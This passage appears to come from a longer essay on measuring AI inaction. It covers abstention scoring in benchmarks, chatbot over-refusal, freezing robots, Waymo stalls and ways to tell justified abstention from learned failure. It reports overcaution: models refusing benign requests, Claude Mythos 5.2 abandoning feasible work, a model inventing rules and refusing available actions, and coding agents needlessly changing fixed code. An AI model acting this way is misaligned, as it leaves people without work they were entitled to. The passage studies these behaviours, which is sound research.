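An idle agent can also rank high in a test that has nothing wrong with it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked language models 6,000 difficult factual questions about fields such as law, health and software. A right answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point, and abstaining scores 0. The total, scaled to run from −100 to 100, is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

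An answer that is nearly right but not precise enough also scores 0. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so "25" scores the same as abstaining, and "28.0" loses a point. The models are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

Only 3 of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would have come 4th. The model that answered least often still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next lowest attempted 65%.

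The idle model scores 0 here because it gives neither right nor wrong answers, and it ranks 4th because all but three of the other models scored below 0. The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The table below shows what three of the models would have scored under other penalties, calculated from their published accuracy and error figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if a wrong answer costs 0.5 | Score at a cost of 1 (as published) | Score at a cost of 2 |
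|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 20 | 5 | −26 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 14 | −10 | −60 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 5 | −6 | −28 |
| A silent model | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The silent model comes last when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.5 and first when it is 2. Its win over 33 of 36 models is therefore little evidence of whether those models were useful to anyone who could easily check an answer. Low scores were also likely because Jackson and colleagues first tried the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough.

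The models could have scored higher than an agent that never answers. Under Chow's rule, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer means that a model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 0.5. GPT-5 was right on 39% of the questions, so it would have scored above zero if it had answered even some of those and skipped the rest. Haiku gave far fewer right answers than GPT-5 but scored higher because it gave fewer than half as many wrong ones.

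Newer models score well above a model that never answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised edition from October 2026, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement since 2025 is probably larger than these scores show.

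The top models reached their scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, so its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% incorrectly. Carbon's published figures imply that it answered only about 59% correctly but only about 5% incorrectly, and that it declined or answered imprecisely on most of the rest. A model that declined every question would outscore Fable 5.1 only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 3 points, and would outscore Carbon only if it were more than about 13.

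Artificial Analysis also ranks models by hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. This rate is useful alongside accuracy, but ranking by it alone would put a model that never answers first, with a rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of the listed models, at 4%, but it was not in the top three for the overall score, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

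All of this concerns testing models with a penalty. Training a model on the same score is riskier, because it can teach the model to stay silent.

### Questions that have no answer

AbstentionBench (2025), the collection that Pan and colleagues used to test their trained models, shows the opposite problem, too little abstention. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, often answer its unanswerable questions. A test on which every question should be answered could not have exposed this.

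A test made up only of unanswerable questions would have the opposite flaw, since a silent model would get full marks. AbstentionBench avoids this by mixing in answerable questions, but a common way of scoring such a mixture is still generous to silence. The F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines (recall) with the share of its refusals that were justified (precision):

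$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A model that declines every question has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share $s$ of questions that are unanswerable, so its F1 is $2s/(1+s)$. It scores 0.67 if half the questions are unanswerable and 0.33 if a fifth are. A model that answers everything scores 0. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore worse than declining everything in the first case but better in the second, so it should be reported with the score for declining everything and the tested model's accuracy on the answerable questions.

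### Power grids and hospital records

A do-nothing baseline is already normal in some fields. For example, organisers of power-grid control contests compare each entry with a controller that never intervenes. This is sensible because a grid has spare capacity and can often run for a long time without intervention.

Suppose a simulated grid stays up for 60% of the test period if nobody touches it. A controller that keeps it up for 65% of the period has achieved an eighth of the possible improvement, while one that keeps it up for 50% has made things worse. Readers need the 60% baseline to see this and to tell how much of the uptime is due to the controller. The 60% reflects electricity that does keep flowing, whereas the idle airline agent's 38% was a scoring error.

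Doing nothing is harder to evaluate in medicine, because researchers can't leave patients untreated to see what happens. Several groups used reinforcement learning to find treatment policies for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and evaluated those policies using old hospital records. Gottesman and colleagues warned that this kind of evaluation can make "no treatment" look like the best policy, because doctors mostly treated the sickest patients.

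A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. A hospital has 1,000 severe cases and 1,000 mild ones. Treatment helps both groups, but doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

| | Death rate if treated | Death rate if untreated | Deaths among treated patients | Deaths among untreated patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40% | 50% | 360 of 900 | 50 of 100 |
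| Mild cases | 5% | 6% | 5 of 100 | 54 of 900 |
| All patients | | | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) | 104 of 1,000 (10.4%) |

Treating everyone would lead to a death rate of 22.5%, compared with 28% if no one were treated. A naive comparison still favours never treating anyone, because the untreated patients died less than a third as often as the treated ones.

Researchers can correct for this bias by comparing patients who were equally ill. This works in the example, but the estimate for severe cases is based on just 100 untreated patients. A policy that spans many hours is harder to judge because few severely ill patients go untreated throughout. The records may also omit some of what doctors saw at the bedside, in which case no adjustment can fully remove the bias.

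As with the airline tasks, the error here is in the evaluation, but testing an idle agent would not expose it. The do-nothing policy would get an excellent score, and nothing in the records would prove the score wrong. The best warning sign is that doctors would find the result absurd.

### Safety scores that an idle agent can win

An agent that attempts nothing gets full marks on any test that only counts violations, so it mattered that Li and Shi also counted their terminal agent's productive actions.

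The way a single score combines safety and completion matters. Suppose three agents are each given ten tasks. The idle agent does nothing. The careful agent completes five tasks without breaking a rule and does not attempt the other five. The reckless agent completes all ten but breaks a rule in five.

| Scoring rule | Idle | Careful | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks without a violation | 100% | 100% | 50% |
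| Share of tasks completed without a violation | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| The same, minus the share of tasks with a violation | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The middle rule stops the idle agent from winning, but it scores a harmful attempt the same as no attempt, so an agent can't lower its score by trying, however likely it is to do damage. The last rule separates the careful agent from the reckless one by penalizing violations. Turner and colleagues scored their small test worlds in the same way.

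Two current benchmarks are closer to the middle rule. AutomationBench-AA tests agents in simulated business software and, according to Artificial Analysis, scores the share of each task's objectives that the agent completes without violating a guardrail. Harvey LAB-AA tests legal work and gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. An agent that submits no document therefore scores the same as one that submits a document with an invented precedent, although a lawyer would much rather receive no document.

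A benchmark can also forbid inaction, as KellyBench did by requiring a bet on every matchday, although agents may then take the smallest action that meets the requirement.

Benchmarks that combine several objectives into one score also need to be tested with an agent that does nothing. If one objective is to leave a record unchanged, the agent meets it without acting. EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, another test on Artificial Analysis' current list, grades agents on the final state of several databases, much as τ-bench did. If some of its tasks call for no change, an agent that does nothing will pass the database checks for those tasks.

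## Deployed systems: chatbots that refuse and cars that stop

Unlike an idle agent in a benchmark, a deployed system that fails to act inconveniences people. A chatbot that refuses a harmless request leaves the user without an answer, and a driverless car that stops in a junction makes other road users find a way round it. Inaction is also harder to explain in deployed systems than in experiments, because developers seldom publish the reward used in training or a record of what else the system could have done.

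### How refusing came to score well

Chatbots learned to refuse partly because of how people rated their answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant on two sets of comparisons. For one set, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses, such as by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one. A separate preference model learned to predict these choices, and its score became the assistant's reward.

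Many early versions of the chatbot that Bai and colleagues trained gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. They might recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues point out that replying "I can't answer that" to a provocative prompt probably earns a very good score. To earn it, a model only has to recognise harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful.

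The comparisons also didn't show the model what a really good response would look like. The crowdworkers marked the worse response, so the data showed only what to avoid. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to respond like a hostage negotiator, by explaining why a request was harmful and trying to talk the user out of it.

For the provocative prompts, the reward was mis-set, since a bare refusal scored about as well as any response could, and the designers wanted more than a refusal. The therapy recommendations are harder to classify. The assistant's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the data but its helpfulness scores were not, so it could probably have earned more by helping. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of requests for help. This would help with a learning trap, but it also makes helpfulness count for more in the total reward,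 so we can't tell from the improvement whether the cause was a learning trap or a mis-set reward.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Preference models trained only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful response, and the reverse was also true. Larger models were better at learning both. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

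*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) finds that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when one model learns both. It also finds that harmlessness training makes a model better at spotting answers that look helpful but are misleading, so this training does more than teach refusal.

For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic began telling its raters to choose the more nuanced and open response when two were about equally harmless. Under this instruction, the older assistant's harmlessness rating fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. A new assistant, trained on an AI model's feedback about harmlessness, was almost never evasive.

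Anthropic's researchers called evasive answers "completely harmless", but considered it important for safety that a model be open about how it reaches its decisions. They also expected a less evasive model to be more helpful.

### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and researchers usually measure it with requests that only look dangerous. *XSTest* (2023) is a small, handwritten set of such prompts. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example "kill a process", which in computing means stopping a running program. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse to explain how to do this.

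The set has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). Without the unsafe prompts, a model that complied with every request would get a perfect score.

XSTest soon became easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (2024) notes that Llama-3 readily answered XSTest's question about the political affiliation of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants. OR-Bench has harder prompts, and Llama-3-70b and GPT-3.5 refused one that asked for legitimate ways to protect assets from being discovered.

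Harder prompts also make it less clear that a refusal is wrong. Someone who wants to hide assets may be worried about burglars or may owe money to a former spouse. The word "legitimate" makes the worry about burglars more likely but doesn't rule out the debt. An over-refusal rate therefore depends on what the people who built the test considered harmless.

Partial refusals, where a model answers only part of a request, are another difficulty. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) counts them separately from full refusals across 580 prompts. It also adds conversations in which the model has to use earlier turns to see that a request is safe.

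Anthropic publishes over-refusal rates in the system cards that accompany its new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how often five models, tested in seven languages, refused requests that were about sensitive subjects but appropriate to answer. The same table shows how often the models gave a harmless response to a harmful request.

| Model | Benign requests refused, model alone | Benign requests refused, on claude.ai | Harmless responses to harmful requests, model alone | Harmless responses to harmful requests, on claude.ai |
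|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.65% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not offered | 97.09% | not offered |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% | 97.46% | 98.79% |

On claude.ai, the company's consumer website, the models also receive standing instructions that include safety rules. Every model tested there refused more benign requests and gave fewer harmful responses. For Opus 5, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points and harmful responses fell by 2.2 points. (The instructions may not explain the whole difference, since Opus 5 always reasons before answering on the website, while the results for the model alone include runs without such reasoning.)

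Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what share of requests are harmful. If 1% of 10,000 sensitive requests are harmful, the website's settings cause about 38 more refusals of benign requests and prevent about 2 harmful responses, or 17 extra refusals for each harmful response prevented. If 10% are harmful, the ratio is less than 2 to 1.

These rates are low, but Anthropic wrote and graded the tests itself, and they cover only its own models. A later *System Card* from Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 also rarely refused benign requests. In computer-security tests, it helped with benign and dual-use tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. In similar tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but over-refused more. Opus 5.5 may simply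 have become more willing to help with any security request, and Sonnet 5 less willing, without either getting better at telling malicious requests from benign ones.

The published rates also leave out the filters that Anthropic runs alongside its models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has stricter filters for cybersecurity and biology. These filters may therefore block a request that the model itself would have answered.

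Anthropic accepts that some of these blocks are mistakes. It gave the previous version, Fable 5.1, a wide safety margin and expected the filters to keep blocking some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution". Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. If the new filters are as robust as Anthropic claims, many of the earlier blocks probably prevented no harm. A block also inconveniences users less than a refusal, because an older model answers the request instead.

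### Partial answers in place of refusals

A chatbot can often do something between answering in full and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced a training method based on this, called safe completions. Earlier training taught models to judge whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse. The new method instead scores the response, penalizing unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewarding the model for helping either directly or indirectly, for example by pointing to a safer alternative.

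Suppose that 90% of the people who ask a certain chemistry question are honest and 10% want to hurt someone. A full answer earns 1 point if the user is honest and loses 20 if not, so it averages 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 points. Refusing scores 0, so it is the correct choice if these are the only two options. A general answer without quantities or instructions might earn 0.6 points if the user is honest and lose 2 if not. It would average 0.54 − 0.2 = 0.34 points, which is better than either a full answer or a refusal.

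This result depends on the penalty being proportional. If training subtracted 20 points for any unsafe content, however mild, the general answer would average 0.54 − 2 = −1.46, and the model would do best to refuse. Refusal can be the better of two options and still be a poor response, because the designer left out a good one or scored it wrongly.

OpenAI reports that safe completions made its models more helpful, improved safety on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and made the remaining failures less severe. Part of the evidence compares GPT-5 with an older model, o3. Those models differ in more than their safety training, so OpenAI's controlled experiments are better evidence for the method.

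### Advice to do nothing

A chatbot can also answer a question by recommending inaction. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (PNAS, 2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared language models with a representative sample of 285 people in the United States. The first study used 22 realistic dilemmas. Some set self-interest against the common good, and others set an action's total benefit against a moral objection to it. The models either gave advice or answered as if they were participants. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

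The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Psychologists call this preference omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that in a follow-up with more natural dilemmas, the models still showed a strong omission bias but the human participants did not.

The models' answers also depended on whether "yes" meant acting or not acting. This can distort measurements of omission bias, because a model that tends to say "no" will seem to favour inaction if every question begins "Should I act?" Asking each question both ways separates a preference for inaction from a tendency to say "no". For example, a model might recommend inaction 90% of the time when "no" means not acting and 60% of the time when "no" means acting. The 75% average shows a preference for inaction, and the 30-point gap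 comes from the wording.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" also changed models' answers in moral tests, and concluded that earlier findings from such tests do not hold up. The models Cheung and colleagues tested are several generations old, so their result may not apply to current chatbots.

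Many moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so a preference for inaction is not necessarily a mistake. Advice that changes with the wording of the question is harder to defend, because the person asking faces the same choice either way.

### The freezing robot problem

Robots that move among people can get stuck even without any learning. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied robots crossing dense crowds. Once the surroundings become complicated enough, the robot's planning program classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

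Suppose three people are walking towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide. The robot can't predict exactly where they will go, so it allows for a range of positions. One second ahead, each person might be anywhere in a strip 0.6 metres wide. A few seconds ahead, each strip is 1.4 metres wide, and three of them side by side cover the corridor. The planner finds no safe path, so the robot stops.

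Trautman and Krause argue that uncertainty has little to do with the problem, so better predictions would do little to fix it. If five people, each 0.5 metres wide, walk abreast down the same corridor with gaps of 0.25 metres between them and beside the walls, a robot 0.6 metres wide will not fit through any gap, even if it knows exactly where each person is heading.

In a real corridor, people make room for the robot. If two neighbours each move 0.2 metres aside, the gap between them becomes 0.65 metres and the robot can pass. The planner doesn't account for this because it predicts each person's path as if the robot were not there. Trautman and Krause solve this by predicting the robot and the people together, so that the plan includes how each of them will avoid the others.

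Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, notes that a feasible path typically exists when the robot freezes. Stopping is therefore a mistake, even though it is correct given the robot's predictions. The opposite error, expecting people to step aside, is more dangerous because the robot may hit someone who hasn't seen it.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) reported that driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, stopped in the middle of rides and disrupted traffic. According to Fortune (2025), some stopped at unlit traffic lights with their hazard lights flashing and did not cross, while others stopped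 inthe intersection and forced drivers to swerve around them.

Three days later, Waymo published its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company explains that its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but may occasionally ask for confirmation before going ahead. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that Saturday, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

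A queue like this can grow quickly when many cars ask for help at once, even if asking is a precaution that normally causes little delay. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and usually receive 2, so each car gets a prompt reply. If an outage raises the number to 15 a minute, 300 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour.

The outage also affected mobile phone networks. Axios pointed out in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that robotaxis which lose contact with remote staff could be a safety risk, especially if hundreds of them stopped during an earthquake, flood or fire.

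These stops were probably programmed, not learned. Waymo says it set up the confirmation protocol out of caution when it first deployed the cars. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also describes the cars as programmed to treat unlit signals as four-way stops. A learned component may still have determined when a car's uncertainty was high enough to trigger a request. The protocol suited a small fleet but had become too cautious for a large one, so Waymo gave the cars information about outages to let them cross more decisively.

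Waymo also ordered some of the stops. When city officials asked residents to stay off the streets, it paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves, so that they would not block emergency vehicles.

Waymo published the figure of 7,000 crossings, but not how many long stops the cars made or how long each stop lasted. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can calculate the share of signals that the cars crossed promptly, or compare the harm from the delays with the risk of crossing without confirmation.

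### Finding the cause from outside

A dispute in November 2026 shows that users can infer little from an AI system's inaction. Users had accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work. Anthropic spokesman Edwin Arbus denied this, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). He suggested that unfinished tasks might result from excessive caution. In long sessions, the model sometimes made up rules for itself and followed them so strictly that it refused to take actions available to it.

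The suspicion had some basis. Arbus acknowledged that for two days in June 2026, Anthropic restricted requests about building advanced language models without telling users. The possible methods included altering the prompt and steering the model's behaviour from inside. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. It abandoned the practice on 10 June and now shows a message when it blocks a request.

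Anthropic's own tests found a separate problem in Claude Mythos 5.2, which sometimes stopped before finishing its work. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, the model stopped without running the experiment in 63% of sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6 to 13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Different instructions and supporting software could reduce these early stops, so at least some of them did not come from a lack of ability.

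An unfinished task could therefore result from a habit learned in training, a rule the model invented, a filter, a hidden restriction or the difficulty of the task. These can look identical to a user. Even Anthropic, which has access to the training data and the reward, asked users to send session identifiers so it could investigate individual cases.

The harms are easier to observe than the causes, and they often affect people who had no say in how cautious the system should be. When a filter blocks a security engineer's harmless request, the engineer has to use an older model. In San Francisco, the stopped cars delayed both their passengers and other drivers who weren't using the service.

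## How to tell correct abstention from failure

Users can rarely find out why a deployed system did nothing, but evaluators can learn more if they are able to rerun the system, change its reward and retrain it.

Suppose an agent is given 100 tasks, abstains on all of them, and scores 0. A success scores 1 and a failure scores −4 (λ = 4), so the break-even probability of success is 0.8. The tasks could be a mixed set, where the agent would succeed with probability 0.95 on 40 tasks and 0.3 on the other 60, or a hard set, where it would succeed with probability 0.3 on all 100.

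| Policy | Score on the mixed set | Score on the hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every task | 40 × 0.75 − 60 × 2.5 = −120 | 100 × −2.5 = −250 |
| Abstain on every task | 0 | 0 |
| Act only on the 40 easy tasks | 30 | (no easy tasks) |

A score of 0 is the best the agent can get on the hard set, but it is 30 points below the best possible score on the mixed set. The evaluator sees the score but not the probabilities, and has to work out which set the agent faced. The first test below takes the least work.

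### Score the do-nothing policy

The evaluator first submits an agent that returns immediately, to detect scoring artefacts such as the 38% that an idle agent scored on τ-bench's airline tasks. In the example, the idle agent scores 0 on both sets, as intended. This rules out a scoring artefact but doesn't distinguish correct abstention from failure.

Benchmark designers can set this baseline in advance. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks for agents that use tools. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction or a broken tool, so the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score 0%. An agent that acts at random with probability $a$ passes a pair with probability $a(1-a)$, which is at most 25%.

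An idle agent can deserve a positive score, as when a power grid stays up without intervention. Even if an idle agent scores zero, an empty file in the right format may still get credit it doesn't deserve.

### Estimate what the best active policy could earn

An idle agent may be in a learning trap if some active policy scores higher than doing nothing under the same reward. That policy can come from a planner, a person or a recorded demonstration. If no active policy scores higher, the agent is either abstaining correctly or following a badly specified reward.

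This comparison misleads if the other party is more capable than the agent. A person who succeeds 99% of the time on every task would earn 95 points on either set. The agent would still be right to abstain on the hard set, because it succeeds there only 30% of the time.

A similar agent's score is a better guide to whether abstention is correct. For the silent model in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained at λ = 20, the natural comparison is the version trained at λ = 10. That version earned 0.559 points per puzzle when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20.

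The agent must also be able to tell which tasks are worth attempting. If it acts on a share $h$ of the easy tasks in the mixed set and a share $f$ of the hard ones, it earns

$$30h - 150f.$$

This is positive only if the agent is more than five times as likely to act on an easy task as on a hard one. With $h$ = 0.8 and $f$ = 0.2, the agent would lose 6 points, so an agent that can't tell the tasks apart any better should abstain on all of them.

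An evaluator can estimate a better policy for a language model by asking the model for its confidence and applying the break-even rule to the reply. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this with ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. With penalties of 10 or more, the rule improved every model's score, but none reached zero. The best result was GPT-5-nano's −0.004 on a penalty-adjusted scale, compared with −0.688 when the model made its own decisions.

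An idle agent would therefore have beaten all ten, with or without the rule. Silence may still not have been the best available policy, because the models were badly overconfident. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points. With better confidence estimates, the models might have identified some questions worth answering.

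### Force the agent to act

A forced-action test measures how often the agent would succeed on tasks where it now abstains. This separates correct abstention from failure if the evaluator looks at individual tasks. On the mixed set, the agent would succeed in 56% of forced attempts. That is below the break-even probability of 80%, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the agent should always abstain.

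One attempt per task is not enough, since the system succeeds at even a hard task three times in ten. With ten attempts per task and a cutoff of eight successes, the evaluator would on average select 39.5 of the 40 easy tasks and 0.1 of the 60 hard ones. Showing with 95% confidence that the success rate on a particular task exceeds 0.8 takes at least 14 attempts, all successful, and a system with a true success rate of 0.95 would succeed 14 times in a row only about half the time. Che and colleagues therefore had good reason to force 256 answers per question in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

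Forced attempts can do damage, so evaluators should run them in a simulator where possible. For example, ten attempts at one hard task lose 25 points on average.

Frequent success in this test shows that the agent could gain by acting on those tasks, provided it can also recognise them. Frequent failure is harder to interpret, because an agent that stopped acting early in training may never have developed the skill, like the footballer who stopped shooting because a teammate was better. Such an agent is right to abstain at its current skill level, but more practice could change that.

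A related method is to run the same tasks with and without an option to quit. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) did this with 12 models and 144 risky scenarios in which another language model simulated the tools. One version of the instructions did not mention quitting, and another required the agent to quit if, for example, it could not rule out harm or needed more information. On scales from 0 to 3, the second version raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly.

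The scores do not fully support this. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the scenarios, but its helpfulness only fell from 1.049 to 1.034. If the runs that ended in quitting had earned no helpfulness points, its average could not have exceeded 0.83, so the scorer must have awarded points to some of them, either for work done before quitting or for the explanation. Without the score of an agent that always quits, it is hard to tell how much useful work quitting prevented. GPT-4o quit 58% of the scenarios and its helpfulness fell from 1.164 to 0.852, so in its case quitting probably prevented some useful work.

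### Change the penalty

The break-even rule predicts how coverage should respond to the penalty.

| Penalty weight λ | Break-even probability | Best coverage on the mixed set | Best coverage on the hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 40% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0% | 0% |

The cleanest version of this test is to train a new agent at each penalty λ. If training works and the agent can tell the tasks apart, coverage on the mixed set rises to 40% once λ is below 19, while coverage on the hard set stays at zero until λ falls below 0.43. The evaluator can therefore distinguish the two cases of zero coverage by training at λ = 1, unless the new agent gets stuck abstaining for the same reason the first one did.

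A test that takes less compute is to keep training the idle agent with the penalty removed (λ = 0). Attempts then can't reduce its reward, so an agent that still never acts is in a learning trap under the new reward. It may still have been right to abstain under the old one. For example, an agent on the hard set may correctly stop acting at λ = 4 and then fail to start again at λ = 0 because it no longer gets any rewards to learn from.

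The evaluator also has to decide how long to wait. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, the model trained at λ = 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but on only about 10% by step 300. Someone who checked only at step 80 would have missed the recovery. One of Che and colleagues' models took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

Stating the penalty in a language model's prompt, instead of training the model with it, works only if the model takes the penalty into account. When Wang and colleagues varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100, the models' confidence and rate of abstention hardly changed. These models answered nearly everything, so a do-nothing policy can't explain their flat response. A model that rarely answers could show the same flat response simply because it ignores the stated penalty.

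Wang and colleagues' measures help to identify this problem. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that follow the break-even rule, given the model's own stated confidence. Regret is the expected score that a wrong decision gives up:

$$(1+\lambda)\,\left|c - \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right|,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence. At λ = 4, a model that is 60% confident and answers anyway has a regret of 5 × 0.2 = 1 point. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, policy consistency ranged from 12% to 62%. Both measures take the model's confidence at face value, so an overconfident model can be perfectly consistent and still lose points.

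Older models could apply the rule when they had nothing else to work out. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* tested three models from 2024 on graduate-level science questions. In one setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was the best choice on every question. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When asked instead to pick one of four identical boxes, one of which held a prize, they refused 93% to 99% of the time under the same scoring.

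Asking for an answer, a confidence and a decision in separate requests also helped. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8, the average score of six models on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31, which is still lower than the score for abstaining on every question.

### Restart training from a policy that acts

If the evaluator suspects a learning trap, the most direct test is to retrain with the same reward, starting from a policy that already acts. On the mixed set, this could be an agent that attempts only the 40 easy tasks. If it keeps acting and earns about 30 points, the reward did not cause the first agent's inaction. On the hard set, an agent that starts by attempting everything loses 250 points and should learn to stop.

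A return to inaction is strong evidence against a trap only if the agent started with a policy that scored above zero. An agent that starts by attempting everything on the mixed set loses 120 points, and training may push it straight back to doing nothing, as happened in Che and colleagues' experiments. Even with a starting score above zero, the evidence isn't conclusive, since the bidders in Kumar and colleagues' simulated auction started by winning and still collapsed.

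The restart should also replace everything that the stuck agent has learned, since perfect behaviour alone did not rescue Matheron and colleagues' stuck agents.

Training can get stuck in an active policy too, so an agent that keeps acting after a restart isn't necessarily right to do so. The evaluator should compare the old and new agents' scores under the full penalty. For the silent model in *Honesty over Accuracy*, a good test would be to continue training the model trained at λ = 10 at λ = 20, where it already scores well.

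### Mix tasks where acting pays with tasks where it does not

The hard set has the same weakness as a test with only unanswerable questions, because an agent that never looks at the tasks scores as well as one that correctly rejects each one. Adding 40 easy tasks distinguishes the two agents. The evaluator should then report how often the agent abstains when it should act and how often it acts when it should abstain.

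Liu and colleagues show why action and abstention need separate scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same on complete pairs, 59.5% and 59.4%. But Gemini correctly handled 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and 65.4% of those that called for abstention, while Claude handled 76.5% and 79.0%. A company would have reason to prefer Claude for an agent that sends payments, and might prefer Gemini for one that drafts reports. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

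The choice of tasks can also hide over-abstention. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of already-fixed bugs. The correct response was to leave the code alone, but the agents changed it in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers then told two models to reproduce the bug first and to make no changes if it was gone.

| Share of cases in which the agent left the code alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
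|---|---|---|
| Bug already fixed, original prompt | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Bug already fixed, new prompt | 80.5% | 88.5% |
| Bug only partly or wrongly fixed, original prompt | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Bug only partly or wrongly fixed, new prompt | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Abstaining is correct in the first two rows and wrong in the last two. The new prompt made the agents more passive in both situations. They still fixed about as many untouched bugs as before, so a test that combined only fixed and untouched bugs would have missed the problem. An evaluator needs some tasks that seem to call for abstention but don't.

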